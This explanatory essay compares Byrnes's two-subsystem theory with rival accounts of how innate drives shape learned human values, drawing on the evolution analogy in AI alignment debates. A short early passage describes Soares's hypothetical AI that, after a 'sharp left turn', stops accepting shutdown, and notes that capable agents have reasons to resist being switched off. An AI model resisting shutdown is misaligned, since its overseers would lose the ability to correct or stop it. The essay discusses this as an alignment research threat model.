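# Innate Drives and Learned Values: Does the Brain Divide Reasoning from Motivation, or the Learned from the Inborn?

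## The claimed gap between human reasoning and human motivation

People are born with some motives and acquire others. A baby feels hunger and pain without being taught, but nobody can want to get out of debt before learning what debt is. Knowledge divides in a similar way. Newborns seem to turn toward faces without having learned to, while everything an engineer knows about rockets comes from study and practice. Philosophers and psychologists have long asked how much of the mind is inborn and how much is learned. The question has recently entered artificial intelligence research too, because some researchers use the human case to predict how very capable AI systems will behave.

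The prediction concerns alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers intend. Researchers distinguish alignment from capabilities, which are what a system can do. One influential claim, here called the asymmetry, is that an agent's capabilities generalize to new situations further than its alignment does. In circumstances unlike its training, an agent would then stay competent while its aims went wrong, which is much more dangerous than failing at both. The best-known argument for the asymmetry is based on human evolution.

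### The argument from human evolution

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) gave the argument its usual form in 2022, in *AGI Ruin* and *A central AI alignment problem* respectively. They treat natural selection as a kind of training process with a single score, inclusive genetic fitness. This is success in passing on one's genes, counting the copies that relatives carry. Selection spread the genes that raised this score and eliminated those that lowered it.

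Human abilities now extend far beyond the tasks that natural selection rewarded. As Soares points out, people reached the Moon without generations of selection for skill at rocket engineering. But people did not come to pursue genetic fitness itself. Our ancestors ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good, and in their surroundings those urges tended to produce children. They could not have acted out of concern for genetic fitness, since nobody had the concept. People today have the concept and could in principle eat and mate for the sake of fitness alone, but they invented condoms and would resist any attempt to replace their enjoyment of food with a calculation.

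Later the same year, Soares's *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* tested the point with imaginary offers. In one, the reader would give up all enjoyment of beautiful scenery in exchange for a mental module that did the same job better by calculation. In another, the reader would die, and the atoms of their body would go into something that spread their genes as effectively as those atoms could. Anyone who cared about fitness above all would accept either offer immediately. Soares argues that parental love is not a counterexample, because most parents would go on loving a child who somehow gave up having a genome.

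Soares also separates two claims that people tend to conflate. The first is that humans do not literally optimize for genetic fitness, which should be uncontroversial. The second is that the future would turn out badly if an AI's goals included human good only in the way that human goals include fitness. Soares believes this too but grants that it is more open to dispute.

One species is a small sample, so the argument depends heavily on explaining why ability and motive should diverge. Yudkowsky's explanation is that beliefs get feedback that goals don't. A wrong belief leads to wrong predictions, and then "reality hits back". The error shows up, whatever the subject, and a learning process can correct it. Factual questions also have close to a single right answer, so training pushes very different learners toward the same answers. Goals aren't corrected this way. If a goal produces good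 behaviour in every situation that the training covers, the training can't distinguish it from the goal the trainer intended. A liking for sweetness and a concern for reproductive fitness would both have led an early human to the same ripe fruit, but they would lead to different choices in a sweet shop.

Soares describes the same contrast with a picture from physics. Good reasoning is like a well into which many different systems slide, because the same lessons about how to think are useful everywhere. A system could use its reasoning for many different goals, and no comparable well draws it toward the one its developers prefer. Learning to reason well may even do harm, since almost any goal gives a capable agent reasons to resist being switched off. Soares illustrates this with a fictional company that trains its AI in many simulated games. The AI learns to let certain characters remove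 it from a game and to answer moral questions correctly. Then its abilities suddenly improve, which Soares calls a "sharp left turn". The corrections to its reasoning carry over to the new situation, but its training to accept being shut down does not.

On Yudkowsky's account, human behaviour diverged from fitness only late in a 50,000-year takeoff. Farming arrived some 40,000 years in, and even then the divergence was not immediate. It came when contraception and much other technology appeared in a burst that was very short by the standards of natural selection. A developer who had watched humans for most of their history would therefore have seen nothing to worry about.

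Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, restates this argument in simpler steps in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025). Humans can generate ideas, keep the ones that hold up, and build on those without limit. This procedure works in any orderly world, for seventeenth-century physics as well as modern biotechnology. It also changes the world its users live in, adding options that did not exist on the savanna, such as ice cream, video games and hormonal birth control. Machine learning researchers use the term distribution shift for a change between the situations a learner trained in and those it later meets, and humans caused this one themselves. Their methods of discovery kept working after the shift because experiments still exposed false ideas, but no experiment exposes a want as mistaken in the same way. Quintin Pope, Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace, among others, dispute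 either the comparison with AI or the conclusion about humans.

### From a fact about evolution to a fact about minds

So far the argument compares what natural selection favoured with what people turned out to want. Readers often take it to mean that the human mind contains one general faculty of reasoning, which can be applied to any subject, and a separate set of narrow motives left by evolution.

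The clearest source for that picture is Yudkowsky's *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007), which predates the 2022 essays. Yudkowsky points out that animals were learning from reward for millions of years before anything like human reasoning existed. No early animal could work out that eating fat in autumn would help it survive the winter, mate in spring and have young in summer. Evolution produced brains in which fatty food is immediately rewarding, and each animal learned which prey tastes best. When the ancestors of humans began to reason across many domains, they reasoned about how to get the things they already found rewarding. Yudkowsky calls this "a relatively simple hack", far simpler than rebuilding the brain around a single goal. In his phrase, selection on the single criterion of fitness had produced "a thousand shards of desire".

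The essay also explains why evolution did not give animals fitness as a goal. People first formulated the idea of natural selection less than two centuries ago, and inclusive fitness is a subtler idea still. Even an animal that had the goal would need a lot of knowledge about what serves it, or it would do worse than a rival that simply liked food. Natural selection works by small changes to what is already there, so it could not quickly rewrite the whole system once reasoning became available, as a human engineer might have.

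Evolutionary psychologists had reached a similar view. A commenter under *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* credits Leda Cosmides and John Tooby with rejecting, in the late 1980s, the idea that animals and people make decisions by maximizing fitness. They instead proposed a collection of separate adaptations, each dealing with one thing that used to correlate with fitness, such as food, mates or kin.

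Human motives may have stopped tracking fitness once people's surroundings changed. This claim is easily confused with a second one, that human motives are narrow, meaning that they attach to a short list of things while reasoning can be about anything. The first claim can be true even if the second is false. For example, someone who campaigns for prisoners in a country they have never visited is doing little for their own genes, but no list of inborn urges includes those prisoners. The second claim is about minds, and testing it requires knowing which parts of a mind are narrow.

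### Some brain regions and some vocabulary

The cortex is the folded outer layer of the brain, as thick as a stack of two or three dimes. Most of the brain's information processing takes place there, according to *Brain Basics*, a guide from the US National Institute of Neurological Disorders and Stroke (NINDS). The basal ganglia, clusters of nerve cells under the cortex, help to start and coordinate movement. The striatum receives most of their incoming signals and has a large role in learning from reward. The amygdala, which is important in learning what to fear, also lies beneath the cortex, according to the textbook chapter *The Brain and Nervous System*.

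Two further regions, the hypothalamus and the brainstem, sit lower down. The hypothalamus, about the size of a pearl, helps to control waking, hunger and the release of hormones, and NINDS describes it as an important emotional centre. The brainstem joins the brain to the spinal cord, keeps the heart and lungs working, and controls some reflexes. Its upper part includes the superior colliculus, which processes signals from the eyes separately from the visual areas of the cortex.

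The other vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto define its main terms in the opening chapter of their textbook, *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction* (2018). Reward is a single number the learner receives at each step, and its whole task is to collect as much as possible over the long run. Sutton and Barto compare reward to pleasure and pain. The reward function is the rule that turns what happens into that number. For a chess program, the rule might give one point for a win and nothing for anything else. For an animal, part of the rule might be that a sweet taste counts for more when the animal is hungry than when it is full.

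Reward is immediate, so a learner also needs to predict what will follow. Sutton and Barto define the "value" of a state as the total reward a learner can expect from that state onward. A state with little immediate reward can have a high value because states with more reward regularly follow it. A learner has to estimate these values from experience, and most of the methods in their book are ways to do so. A value estimate in this sense is a forecast of reward, which is different from a value such as honesty.

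Some learners also build a world model, a set of concepts and predictions about how their surroundings work, which lets them think through a course of action before trying it. A person's world model ranges from how a cup falls to how a mortgage works.

An innate drive is a circuit, specified by the genome, that makes some states rewarding or aversive without prior learning. A learned value is a lasting preference, acquired during life, about something the genome could not have specified in advance. Byrnes gives the examples of people who care intensely about where Jupiter is in the sky or exactly which tattoos they have.

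### The rival reading

On another view, the main division in the mind is between the innate and the learned, and both include knowledge and motivation. On this view, the innate parts are narrow detectors, reflexes and drives, mostly in the hypothalamus and brainstem, each of which responds to cues that the genome could specify in advance. The cortex, the striatum and much of the amygdala contribute little at first and become useful by learning. What they learn is broad, because a learner can form a concept of nearly anything it meets. Most of what people call their values is learned, since it concerns things like debt, justice or a particular friend.

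Byrnes has worked this out in the most detail. His *Two subsystems: Learning & Steering*, last revised in January 2026, presents it as a theory of two interacting subsystems. Others hold versions of it. *Shard Theory: An Overview* describes a newborn as having hardwired reward circuitry below the cortex and an untrained cortex above, and treats adult values as the product of the two. An essay in the magazine Asterisk gives a good example of the kind of motive in question, an imagined case of feeling ashamed after making a mistake in front of an admired scientist. The shame is a strong motive, yet nothing in the genome could refer to scientists.

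Learned values are still connected to innate drives. In the announcement of his 2026 revision, Byrnes maintains that every human desire, including the desire for compassion or justice, comes directly or indirectly from innate reward. Experience supplies the thing in the world that the desire is about.

### Four kinds of mental content

The two readings are hard to tell apart if we compare only rocketry with hunger. Rocketry is learned knowledge and hunger is an innate drive, so they differ in both respects, and either reading predicts that the first will be flexible and the second narrow. The other two combinations, innate knowledge and learned drives, are more informative. In the table, a drive or type of knowledge is "narrow" if a fixed set of cues triggers it and no amount of learning extends it to new cases. It is "flexible" if it can come to concern anything the person can form a concept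 of.

| Kind | Examples | If the line runs between reasoning and motivation | If the line runs between innate and learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innate knowledge | A mouse's detector for an expanding dark shape overhead; a newborn's attention to faces | Flexible | Narrow |
| Learned knowledge | The smell of one particular tree; rocketry | Flexible | Flexible |
| Innate drives | Hunger; pain | Narrow | Narrow |
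| Learned values | Wanting to get out of debt; caring about a tattoo | Narrow | Flexible |

The mouse's detector is an example of the first row. An expanding dark shape in the upper part of the visual field often means a diving bird, and Byrnes describes a brainstem circuit that connects the detection of such a shape directly to running away. Recognizing a threat is a crude kind of knowledge. If knowledge as such were flexible, the detector should improve as the mouse learns more about birds. If innate things are narrow, it should keep responding to the same crude cue even in an old and experienced mouse. In the last row, the predictions are reversed. If motives as such are narrow, an acquired value should stay close to the few things that evolution made rewarding, and should not extend to new situations that the person comes to understand. If learned things are flexible, someone who cares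 about fairness should be able to care about it in a tax code or an online game as readily as in the sharing of food.

Some cases do not fit neatly into one row. The mouse's circuit joins a detector to an urge to flee, so filing it under knowledge is partly a matter of convenience. A newborn's attention to faces could count as a small drive. Even so, the two readings make opposite predictions about the first and last rows, and evidence from brain cells, newborns, twins or trained AI systems can decide between the readings only to the extent that it bears on those rows.

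## How innate drives could train a learning brain

If people learn most of their values, something must train them to value one thing over another. Adults lie awake worrying about debt, even though a bank statement has no taste or smell for an innate drive to respond to. Anyone who places the brain's main division between the innate and the learned has to explain how narrow innate drives could lead to such a worry.

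Evolution may have supplied training signals along with a brain that can learn from them. Adam Marblestone, Greg Wayne and Konrad Kording proposed in 2016 that the brain has many specific cost functions. In machine learning, a cost function is a score for how badly a system is doing, and training adjusts the system to lower it. Marblestone later suggested in Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* that evolution built many such functions to train different parts of the cortex for the animal's way of life. That would explain why squirrels learn to bury nuts and humans learn to deceive each other, even though the learning parts of their brains have largely the same structure.

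The training signals can be crude. Marblestone cites a 2012 model by Ullman, Harari and Dorfman in which infants start with a detector for one thing setting another in motion, but no concept of hands or gaze. The mover is usually a hand, so the detector in effect labels hands, and the infant can learn what hands look like. An infant who also has an innate face detector can then learn to judge where someone is looking, because people tend to look toward their hands.

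Byrnes's theory goes further by specifying which parts of the brain do the training and which parts learn, and by proposing a mechanism that connects crude innate signals to ideas the learner forms later.

### Which parts learn from scratch

Byrnes calls the two parts the learning subsystem and the steering subsystem. The learning subsystem learns from scratch, meaning its outputs at first help the animal no more often than chance would, and become useful only through learning within the animal's lifetime. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, last revised in January 2026, Byrnes compares it to an artificial neural network that starts with random connection strengths, and to an empty flash drive. The hippocampus, a region important for memory, is a biological example. Recalling events is very useful, but only once an animal has memories. Byrnes thinks the whole cortex, the striatum and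 the cerebellum (a structure at the back of the brain that helps coordinate movement) are memory systems in this sense, though some are very elaborate.

These regions make up more than 90% of the human brain by volume. The cortex and striatum, counting the hippocampus and most of the amygdala, account for about 80%, and the cerebellum for about 10%. The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is the steering subsystem. Byrnes expects minor exceptions, such as the thalamus, which doesn't fully meet his definition of learning from scratch, though much of its work is part of the cortex's learning.

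Byrnes also compares species by how much of the brain the telencephalon, which is mostly cortex and striatum, takes up. The share is 87% in humans, 79% in chimpanzees, 77% in certain parrots, 51% in chickens, 45% in crocodiles and 22% in frogs. He concludes that flexible behaviour requires a very large learning subsystem. The figures fit that conclusion, but they are weak evidence about whether the cortex starts out useless, because a bigger cortex could help an animal even if it came with a good deal of innate knowledge.

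His argument from uniformity is more direct. An adult's cortex handles vision, speech, movement and planning, yet its areas look broadly alike under the microscope. Some areas have three layers of cells and others six, with gradual transitions between them. If these were unrelated kinds of machinery, the intermediate forms would be hard to explain, because a computer program halfway between two unrelated ones usually doesn't work. A single learning procedure could account for both the similarity and the variety, because it would learn different jobs from different inputs and training signals. The argument depends on the cortex being uniform, and neuroscientists disagree about how uniform it is.

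By "learning from scratch", Byrnes means that no part of the cortex does anything useful before it has learned. People often take the phrase to mean that the cortex is a blank slate, but Byrnes thinks the genome supplies a lot of what is in it, including the rules by which connections change, the large-scale wiring, and settings such as how fast each area learns and at what age. Even a cortex with 50,000 different learning rules in 50,000 patches could learn from scratch in this sense. Finding innate structure in the cortex therefore doesn't refute the theory, though finding innate skill there would.

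The theory doesn't favour nurture over nature. Byrnes imagines a bird whose brainstem can judge whether a song is good but has no instructions for producing one. A learning circuit finds the right movements by trial and error. Every bird of the species ends up singing the same song, and a naturalist would rightly call it innate, even though the circuit controlling it learned from scratch.

Learning from scratch is also narrower than brain plasticity, which means any lasting change in the brain. Mice that keep winning fights become more aggressive because of a lasting change in the hypothalamus, and rats that repeatedly run short of salt develop a stronger appetite for it. Byrnes compares these changes to a counter in a computer program. The genome fixes what the counter measures and what it affects, and experience changes only the number. The superior colliculus changes in a slightly more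 complicated way. It keeps its maps of sights, sounds and eye movements aligned, and can correct them in an animal wearing prism glasses. Byrnes guesses that this might take about eight adjustable numbers, whereas the learning subsystem has billions or trillions.

Researchers are divided on the theory. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, Byrnes counts the computational neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly among its likely supporters and names a 2017 book by George Ellis and Mark Solms, *Beyond Evolutionary Psychology*, as the closest published match. He expects opposition from Cosmides, Tooby and Steven Pinker, who think that evolution built specialized modules into the mind, and from the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum. Researchers who speak of "evolutionary pretraining" also disagree with him, because they think of the newborn cortex as a network that has already had some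 useful training.

### Business logic and a second set of senses

Programmers use "business logic" for the parts of a program that carry out specific real-world requirements, such as the lines in tax software that apply a certain rate above a certain income. Byrnes thinks of the genome as the brain's source code and argues that it must contain business logic too. An animal needs particular responses to particular situations, such as making digestive enzymes when it eats. In his theory, the steering subsystem contains these rules.

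Some of the rules produce behaviour directly, like the mouse's flight from an expanding dark shape. This makes sense for anything an animal has to do from birth, or where one mistake would kill it. Other rules produce the signals that train the learning subsystem. A learning program can become good at chess or Go, depending on which game it plays and what it is rewarded for, and Byrnes thinks a human cortex and a squirrel's differ for similar reasons.

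Some drives may exist mainly to get learning started. Byrnes suspects that young brains need innate curiosity, along with something that draws their attention to faces and speech. An adult might seek out surprises just as eagerly, but because they have learned that new information tends to be useful. So it can be hard to tell from behaviour alone whether a motive is innate or learned.

A hardwired response needs a hardwired trigger. The visual cortex can't provide one, because the genome can't specify in advance which cortical neurons will learn to respond to birds. The steering subsystem therefore needs its own sensory processing. It processes vision in the superior colliculus, while the learning subsystem uses the visual cortex. Taste signals go both to an area of the cortex and to a cluster of cells in the medulla, the lowest part of the brainstem. Smell also seems to have two routes.

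In *The Accidental Mind*, the neuroscientist David Linden uses this duplication as a central example of evolution's clumsy design. Byrnes thinks it is good design, because a learning system and a set of fixed rules need different things from the same input. Fruit flies have a similar arrangement. Their smell signals go to both the mushroom body, where the fly learns associations, and the lateral horn, which handles innate responses. Our last common ancestor with insects lived about 700 million years ago, so the arrangement either is at least that old or evolved more than once. Both possibilities suggest that it is useful.

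### Why this is not the triune brain

The theory resembles the much older idea of a "triune brain", which Paul MacLean and Carl Sagan popularized in the 1960s and 1970s. It held that the brain has three layers that evolved one after another. The lowest layer was a reptilian brain, made up of the brainstem and basal ganglia. The next was a limbic system for emotion, which surrounded the first and included the hypothalamus, hippocampus and amygdala. The top layer was the neocortex, where reasoning took place.

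Neuroscientists have rejected this history. The earliest vertebrates, half a billion years ago, already had forerunners of all three layers. Byrnes agrees that MacLean was wrong, though he admits that his own two parts look a bit like MacLean's three. In his account, the first vertebrates had simple learning and steering subsystems, and both have grown more elaborate since. He groups the striatum, the main input region of the basal ganglia, with the cortex, whereas MacLean put the basal ganglia with the brainstem. He also places the hypothalamus and hippocampus in different subsystems, while MacLean combined them in the limbic system.

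The triune brain model also suggests that a rational new brain restrains a primitive old one, which would put reasoning and motivation in separate parts of the brain. Byrnes rejects that division. When someone goes on hunger strike for political freedom, Byrnes argues, the urge to eat and the wish for freedom both get their force from innate drives. The wish for freedom couldn't come from the cortex alone, because the cortex on its own could only predict what would happen, with no basis for preferring freedom to ironing the wrinkles out of dollar bills. In Byrnes's view, the subsystems are more like two gears in one machine than two agents fighting for control.

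He still has to explain why hunger feels like an intrusion while the cause feels like part of oneself. He answers that planning to control oneself involves thinking about oneself, which brings to mind how one looks to other people. That thought triggers innate social feelings such as pride. This explanation is plausible but much more speculative than the anatomy.

### From a thought to a reward and back

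Byrnes describes motivation as a loop between the two subsystems:

1. The cortex produces a thought, such as a memory, a plan or the intention to stand up. The person's senses and world model limit what the thought can be. Someone at a desk in Boston can imagine diving off Madagascar but can't believe that they are doing it.
2. A large set of learned predictors, which Byrnes calls Thought Assessors, respond to the thought. Each one estimates a single thing that the steering subsystem is about to do, such as release a stress hormone or produce tears. One of them estimates the thought's valence, meaning how good or bad it is overall.
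3. The steering subsystem combines these estimates with its own information about hunger, pain and so on. It then sets the actual valence and triggers any bodily reactions.
4. If the valence is positive, the thought persists and can lead to action. If it is negative, the cortex drops the thought and produces another.
5. Where an estimate differed from what the steering subsystem did, the error adjusts the predictor.

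This lets fixed circuits respond to learned ideas without representing them. No innate circuit could detect the thought of kittens shivering in the rain. But if similar thoughts have preceded crying, the predictor for tears will respond to this one. The steering subsystem receives only the estimate that tears are likely, a signal the genome could have prepared it for.

Often the steering subsystem has no information of its own about whether a plan is going well. Suppose someone feels cold and spends thirty seconds going upstairs for a sweater. Nothing pleasant has happened yet, so on Byrnes's account the steering subsystem adopts the predictor's estimate, which keeps the person walking. Once the sweater is on, innate circuits for warmth and touch supply a signal that doesn't depend on the estimate. Byrnes calls this an override, and it corrects the predictor if the sweater is itchy.

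To explain why a brain would have many predictors rather than just one for valence, Byrnes points to an experiment in which rats learned that a cue meant an unpleasantly salty taste. When the rats later became short of salt, the cue attracted them. If they had learned only that the cue was bad, they would have had to taste the salt again before changing their behaviour. But if a separate predictor signals that salt is coming, an innate circuit can treat that signal as good when the animal needs salt.

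Other evidence comes from fruit flies and songbirds. Asterisk reports that flies have about 20 kinds of neuron that release dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in learning from reward, and that each kind sends signals to its own compartments of the mushroom body. So even a tiny brain can use many training signals at once. Byrnes makes a much bigger claim when he supposes that humans have hundreds or thousands of Thought Assessors.

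Young songbirds memorize an adult's song and then practise it thousands of times. As they practise, some of their dopamine neurons signal whether a note came closer to the memorized version or further from it. The same circuits suppress these error signals when the bird sings to a mate. The genome couldn't have contained one particular tutor's song, so something learned is helping to determine a training signal, which is a central part of Byrnes's theory. However, Marblestone is interpreting the evidence when he says the bird makes the comparison with something like a Thought Assessor, and he describes the theory as "far from validated in its details".

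### A child and a slice of cake

The correction of predictors resembles temporal-difference learning, a standard method in reinforcement learning. Its basic rule is:

V ← V + α(r + γV′ − V)

V is the value estimate for the learner's present state, V′ is the estimate for the next state, and r is the reward received on the way there. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of an error to correct at once. The discount factor γ, also between 0 and 1, sets how much a later reward counts compared with an immediate one. The brackets contain the prediction error, which is the difference between how things now look and what the learner expected. The arrow means that the right-hand side replaces the old V.

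Imagine a child who has never tasted cake. Each time cake is offered, the child thinks about it, lifts a forkful, and then tastes it. The taste produces a reward of 10 and ends the episode, so there is no later value to add. α is 0.5, γ is 0.9, and both value estimates start at 0.

With the first slice, moving from the thought to the forkful changes nothing, because the forkful has no value yet. The taste then produces an error of 10 + 0 − 0 = 10. Adding half of that error to the estimate for the forkful raises it to 5. With the second slice, the thought leads to a forkful that is now worth 5. The error is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, so the estimate for the thought rises by half of that, to 2.25.

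| Slice | Error after the thought | New value of the thought | Error after the forkful | New value of the forkful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 2.25 | 5 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 8.75 |
| 4 | 3.38 | 6.19 | 1.25 | 9.38 |

If this continues, the forkful settles at 10 and the thought at 9. The thought of cake has no taste, but it now has a high value, so it tends to persist and the child asks for cake. Only the reward for the taste was innate. The child also needed a concept of cake, which this rule doesn't provide. Byrnes thinks the cortex forms such concepts mostly by learning to predict upcoming sensory input.

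In this example, value moves back by only one time step per slice of cake, which would be too slow for learning long plans. If each step lasted 0.3 seconds, someone would need roughly ten million vacations to learn to plan one a month ahead. Byrnes solves this by proposing that a single concept can stay active throughout. The child thinks of cake both while asking for it and while eating it, so a predictor that responds to the concept can learn from one slice. Byrnes imagines himself eating a slice of prinsesstårta, a Swedish cake, and still wanting another slice two years later.

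Byrnes suggests that planning works in a similar way. An idle thought about cake often leads to a definite plan to get some, which often leads to eating it. Thoughts closer to eating the cake therefore gain more value, and the person tends to move from daydream to plan to phone call. Byrnes admits that he has no rigorous model of this step. *Social agency*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes instead that Byrnes has learned from other people to associate thinking about food with ordering it, and does not work the plan out from a world model. Both explanations fit an ordinary trip to the bakery, but they would differ if every bakery were closed and the person had to find a way to get cake that nobody had ever shown them.

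These estimates can change quickly. If the fifth slice had no taste, the estimate for the forkful would drop from 9.38 to 4.69. Learned values such as honesty last longer, and Byrnes thinks that people can come to care about acting with integrity even when they are certain that nobody will find out. Part of the reason may be that no innate sense can test honesty the way the tongue tests cake, supplying an override as soon as the cake disappoints. Without an override, the predictor still learns, but only from other learned estimates. Each new estimate corrects the one before it, just as the thought of cake gained value from the forkful. Honesty would lose value if it regularly led to thoughts that felt worse than expected, which may seldom happen to someone who thinks well of honest people.

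### Three accounts of learned values

Byrnes traces every human motive to the steering subsystem. He argues that if you keep asking why someone wants something, you eventually reach something that simply feels good or bad, and that this feeling must come from an innate drive. He also notes that if MuZero, a program that learned to play board games through reinforcement learning, always received zero reward, it would act at random forever and never start fighting for justice. This shows that a learner of that kind needs some source of reward, but not how much of a value's content comes from the reward. Byrnes can't say which innate circuits lie behind many ordinary motives, such as wanting to do a silly dance in front of a mirror.

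Shard theory, proposed by Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, describes the innate part in less detail and puts more weight on each person's history. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), where Turner was then a researcher, gives the example of a friend's smile. Seeing the smile activates the brain's reward circuitry, which strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to spend time with the friend or telling a joke. The result is a "shard", an influence on decisions that becomes active in similar situations. In *Shard Theory*'s example, a baby who enjoys juice learns to grab the pouch, then to move toward it, and later to work out where it might be. An adult has many shards, each favouring the kinds of plans that used to lead to reward.

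Pope and Turner accept that evolution nudges people toward things like friendship, so they differ from Byrnes partly in degree. They also describe values differently. Byrnes's Thought Assessors estimate what the steering subsystem will do. Pope and Turner's shards are tendencies to choose certain things, formed by past rewards, and they needn't involve expecting further reward.

Beren Millidge, who works in neuroscience and AI, thinks innate drives matter less than either of these accounts suggests. People in rich countries can usually satisfy hunger and thirst easily, and in Millidge's view the innate reward signal then gives them little guidance. They rely instead on what their culture has taught them a person should do. Their values are mainly language-like concepts, which they learn by hearing how others talk, praise and blame. These concepts can guide plans directly, and signals from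 the cortex can also influence the dopamine system, so that living up to a concept becomes rewarding.

Millidge uses this to explain why political opinions come in bundles. If people hear two causes mentioned together often enough, approval of one spreads to the other, even if the two aren't logically connected. An account based only on food, warmth and pain would have trouble explaining that, but Byrnes also includes an innate drive for social status, which he thinks people still have when they are warm and well fed. He also objects to Millidge's emphasis on language, since people can value what a word means in one sense and not in another. Millidge replied that "linguistic" was meant to cover abstract concepts in general, and agreed that status is innately rewarding. But he still thinks people act on their community's values, which determine what brings status.

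Much of the remaining disagreement is about whether a value can guide behaviour without support from the steering subsystem. Byrnes says it can't, because a thought persists only if its valence is positive. Millidge thinks a person can simply ask what someone in their position ought to do and act on the answer. The two views lead to different predictions about a hypothetical patient whose cortex works normally but whose steering subsystem has stopped producing positive valence. If Byrnes is right, the patient would understand good manners but not keep them up, whereas on Millidge's view familiar social behaviour should continue, at least for a while.

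People with psychopathy provide a rough natural version of this test. Byrnes observes that they can correctly explain what is just or honourable without being moved by it. In *The Psychopath Test*, the journalist Jon Ronson describes attempts to teach them empathy, after which they were mainly better at faking it. This suggests that learning a culture's moral concepts isn't enough to make someone care about them. The evidence is largely anecdotal, though, and Millidge's account can accommodate some of it. Someone who gets little pleasure from approval or affection would also miss many of the experiences that normally connect moral concepts to reward.

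Another observation would help to distinguish Byrnes's account from Pope and Turner's. Suppose a child has learned to share toys at home, where sharing brought smiles, and then joins an online game in which players can share supplies. If the child's value is a shard tied to the sight of toys and faces, it may not become active in the game. If the value is attached to the concept of sharing, it should carry over as soon as the child sees that the game offers the same choice. The test wouldn't be perfect, because an abstract concept can also activate a shard. But it would help show how flexible learned values are, since a value tied to familiar surroundings could fail in a new situation that the person understood perfectly well.

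## Can the genome refer to a concept not yet learned?

Byrnes's learned predictors let innate circuits respond to ideas without representing them. This indirect arrangement would hardly be necessary if genes could build a circuit that made people dislike the thought of dying, or of cheating on a partner. There are two arguments that genes mostly can't do this. One concerns how much information the genome can hold, and the other whether an inherited circuit could find a concept that the brain forms only later.

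### How much wiring a genome can hold

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, compared the size of the genome with the size of the brain's wiring diagram. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each can take one of four forms, which amounts to 2 bits of information, so the whole genome holds at most 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. The brain has about 100 billion neurons with at least a thousand connections each, which makes about 100 trillion connections, or synapses. A complete wiring list would have to name the target of every synapse. Since 37 binary digits are just enough to give each of 100 billion neurons its own number, the list would need

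37 bits × 100 trillion synapses = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, or about 460 terabytes.

That is roughly 600,000 times what the genome can hold, even if the whole genome described the brain. The inputs are rough, but a hundredfold error in any one of them wouldn't close the gap.

Small animals don't face the same limit. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and a table of which ones connect to which takes about 90,000 bits. The worm's genome can hold about 200 million bits. Worms of the same inbred strain have largely the same wiring.

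So the human genome can't contain a complete wiring list for the brain, but it can contain rules that generate the wiring. A rule as short as "connect to your four nearest neighbours" specifies a grid of any size. The genome also has room to list a few particular circuits in full. A detector made of a thousand neurons with a thousand synapses each would take 37 million bits, less than 1% of the genome. So if people have no inborn detector for infidelity, lack of space can't be the reason.

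Zador himself uses the calculation to argue that a great deal is innate. He thinks most animal behaviour comes from the genome, which has to compress it through a "genomic bottleneck". For example, closely related species of deer mice dig very different burrows, and a mouse raised by a foster mother of another species still digs like its biological parents. He also thinks learning builds on innate structure. When young rats first explore outside the nest, cells in the hippocampus immediately begin to map the space, although each map depends on the place. Byrnes could accept the finding about rats, since he allows for innate wiring and learning rules, but Zador expects much more innate skill than Byrnes does.

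### Growing a skilled network from a small genome

In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024), Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, including Zador, tested how much skill can pass through such a bottleneck. They used a large artificial neural network to represent the brain and a much smaller one to represent the genome. Each neuron in the large network had a binary label. Given the labels of any two neurons, the small network produced the strength of their connection, so running it on every pair generated the whole large network.

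The researchers trained the two networks in turns. They first trained the large network briefly on a task, such as recognizing handwritten digits. Then they trained the small network to reproduce the resulting connections. Its imperfect copy became the large network's next starting point, and they repeated the cycle, 500 times for the digits. To measure innate skill, they generated a fresh large network and tested it on new images before training it. Guessing would have scored 10% on each of these tasks.

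| Task | Compression | Accuracy before training | Accuracy of an ordinary trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Colour photographs in ten categories | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

In the most compressed version of the digit task, 613 numbers generated a network defined by 636,010. Accuracy fell to 10% when the researchers shuffled the connections, so the skill depended on their specific pattern. In BeamRider, a video game about shooting down enemy ships, a generated network played almost as well from its first episode as a trained one, even at about 3,500-fold compression. Ordinary training often taught a simulated running animal to move strangely, such as by gliding along upside down, while networks generated after 4.9-fold compression made it run normally.

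Even 3,500-fold compression is far short of 600,000-fold. Shuvaev and colleagues expect their method to compress larger networks further, because doubling the number of neurons adds only one digit to each label. A more serious difference from biology is that the trained connections fed back into the artificial genome, whereas what an animal learns doesn't rewrite its genes. The experiment therefore shows that very compact instructions for a skill can exist, but it is weaker evidence that natural selection could produce them.

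The inherited skills were also fairly narrow. A network that inherited the ability to read digits learned to recognize clothing slightly more slowly than a random network. The photograph network did better when the researchers moved it to pictures of house numbers. Its first two layers, which respond to general visual features, sped up learning, but its last two layers slowed learning down. These results are roughly what we would expect if innate knowledge were narrow, though artificial networks trained on small images are only weak evidence about brains.

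In these networks, each pixel and each of the ten possible answers had a fixed label from the start, so the artificial genome could always refer to the relevant inputs and outputs. A detector for thoughts of death would lack this advantage.

### A concept with no fixed address

In *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022), Alex Turner argues that learned concepts have no such fixed place. A person's world model is probably in the cortex, and Turner thinks the cortex probably starts with random connections. If so, experience determines which cells come to represent a concept such as death, and how. Even the broad area that processes language differs from person to person, so the location of a single concept within it can't be predicted from the genome.

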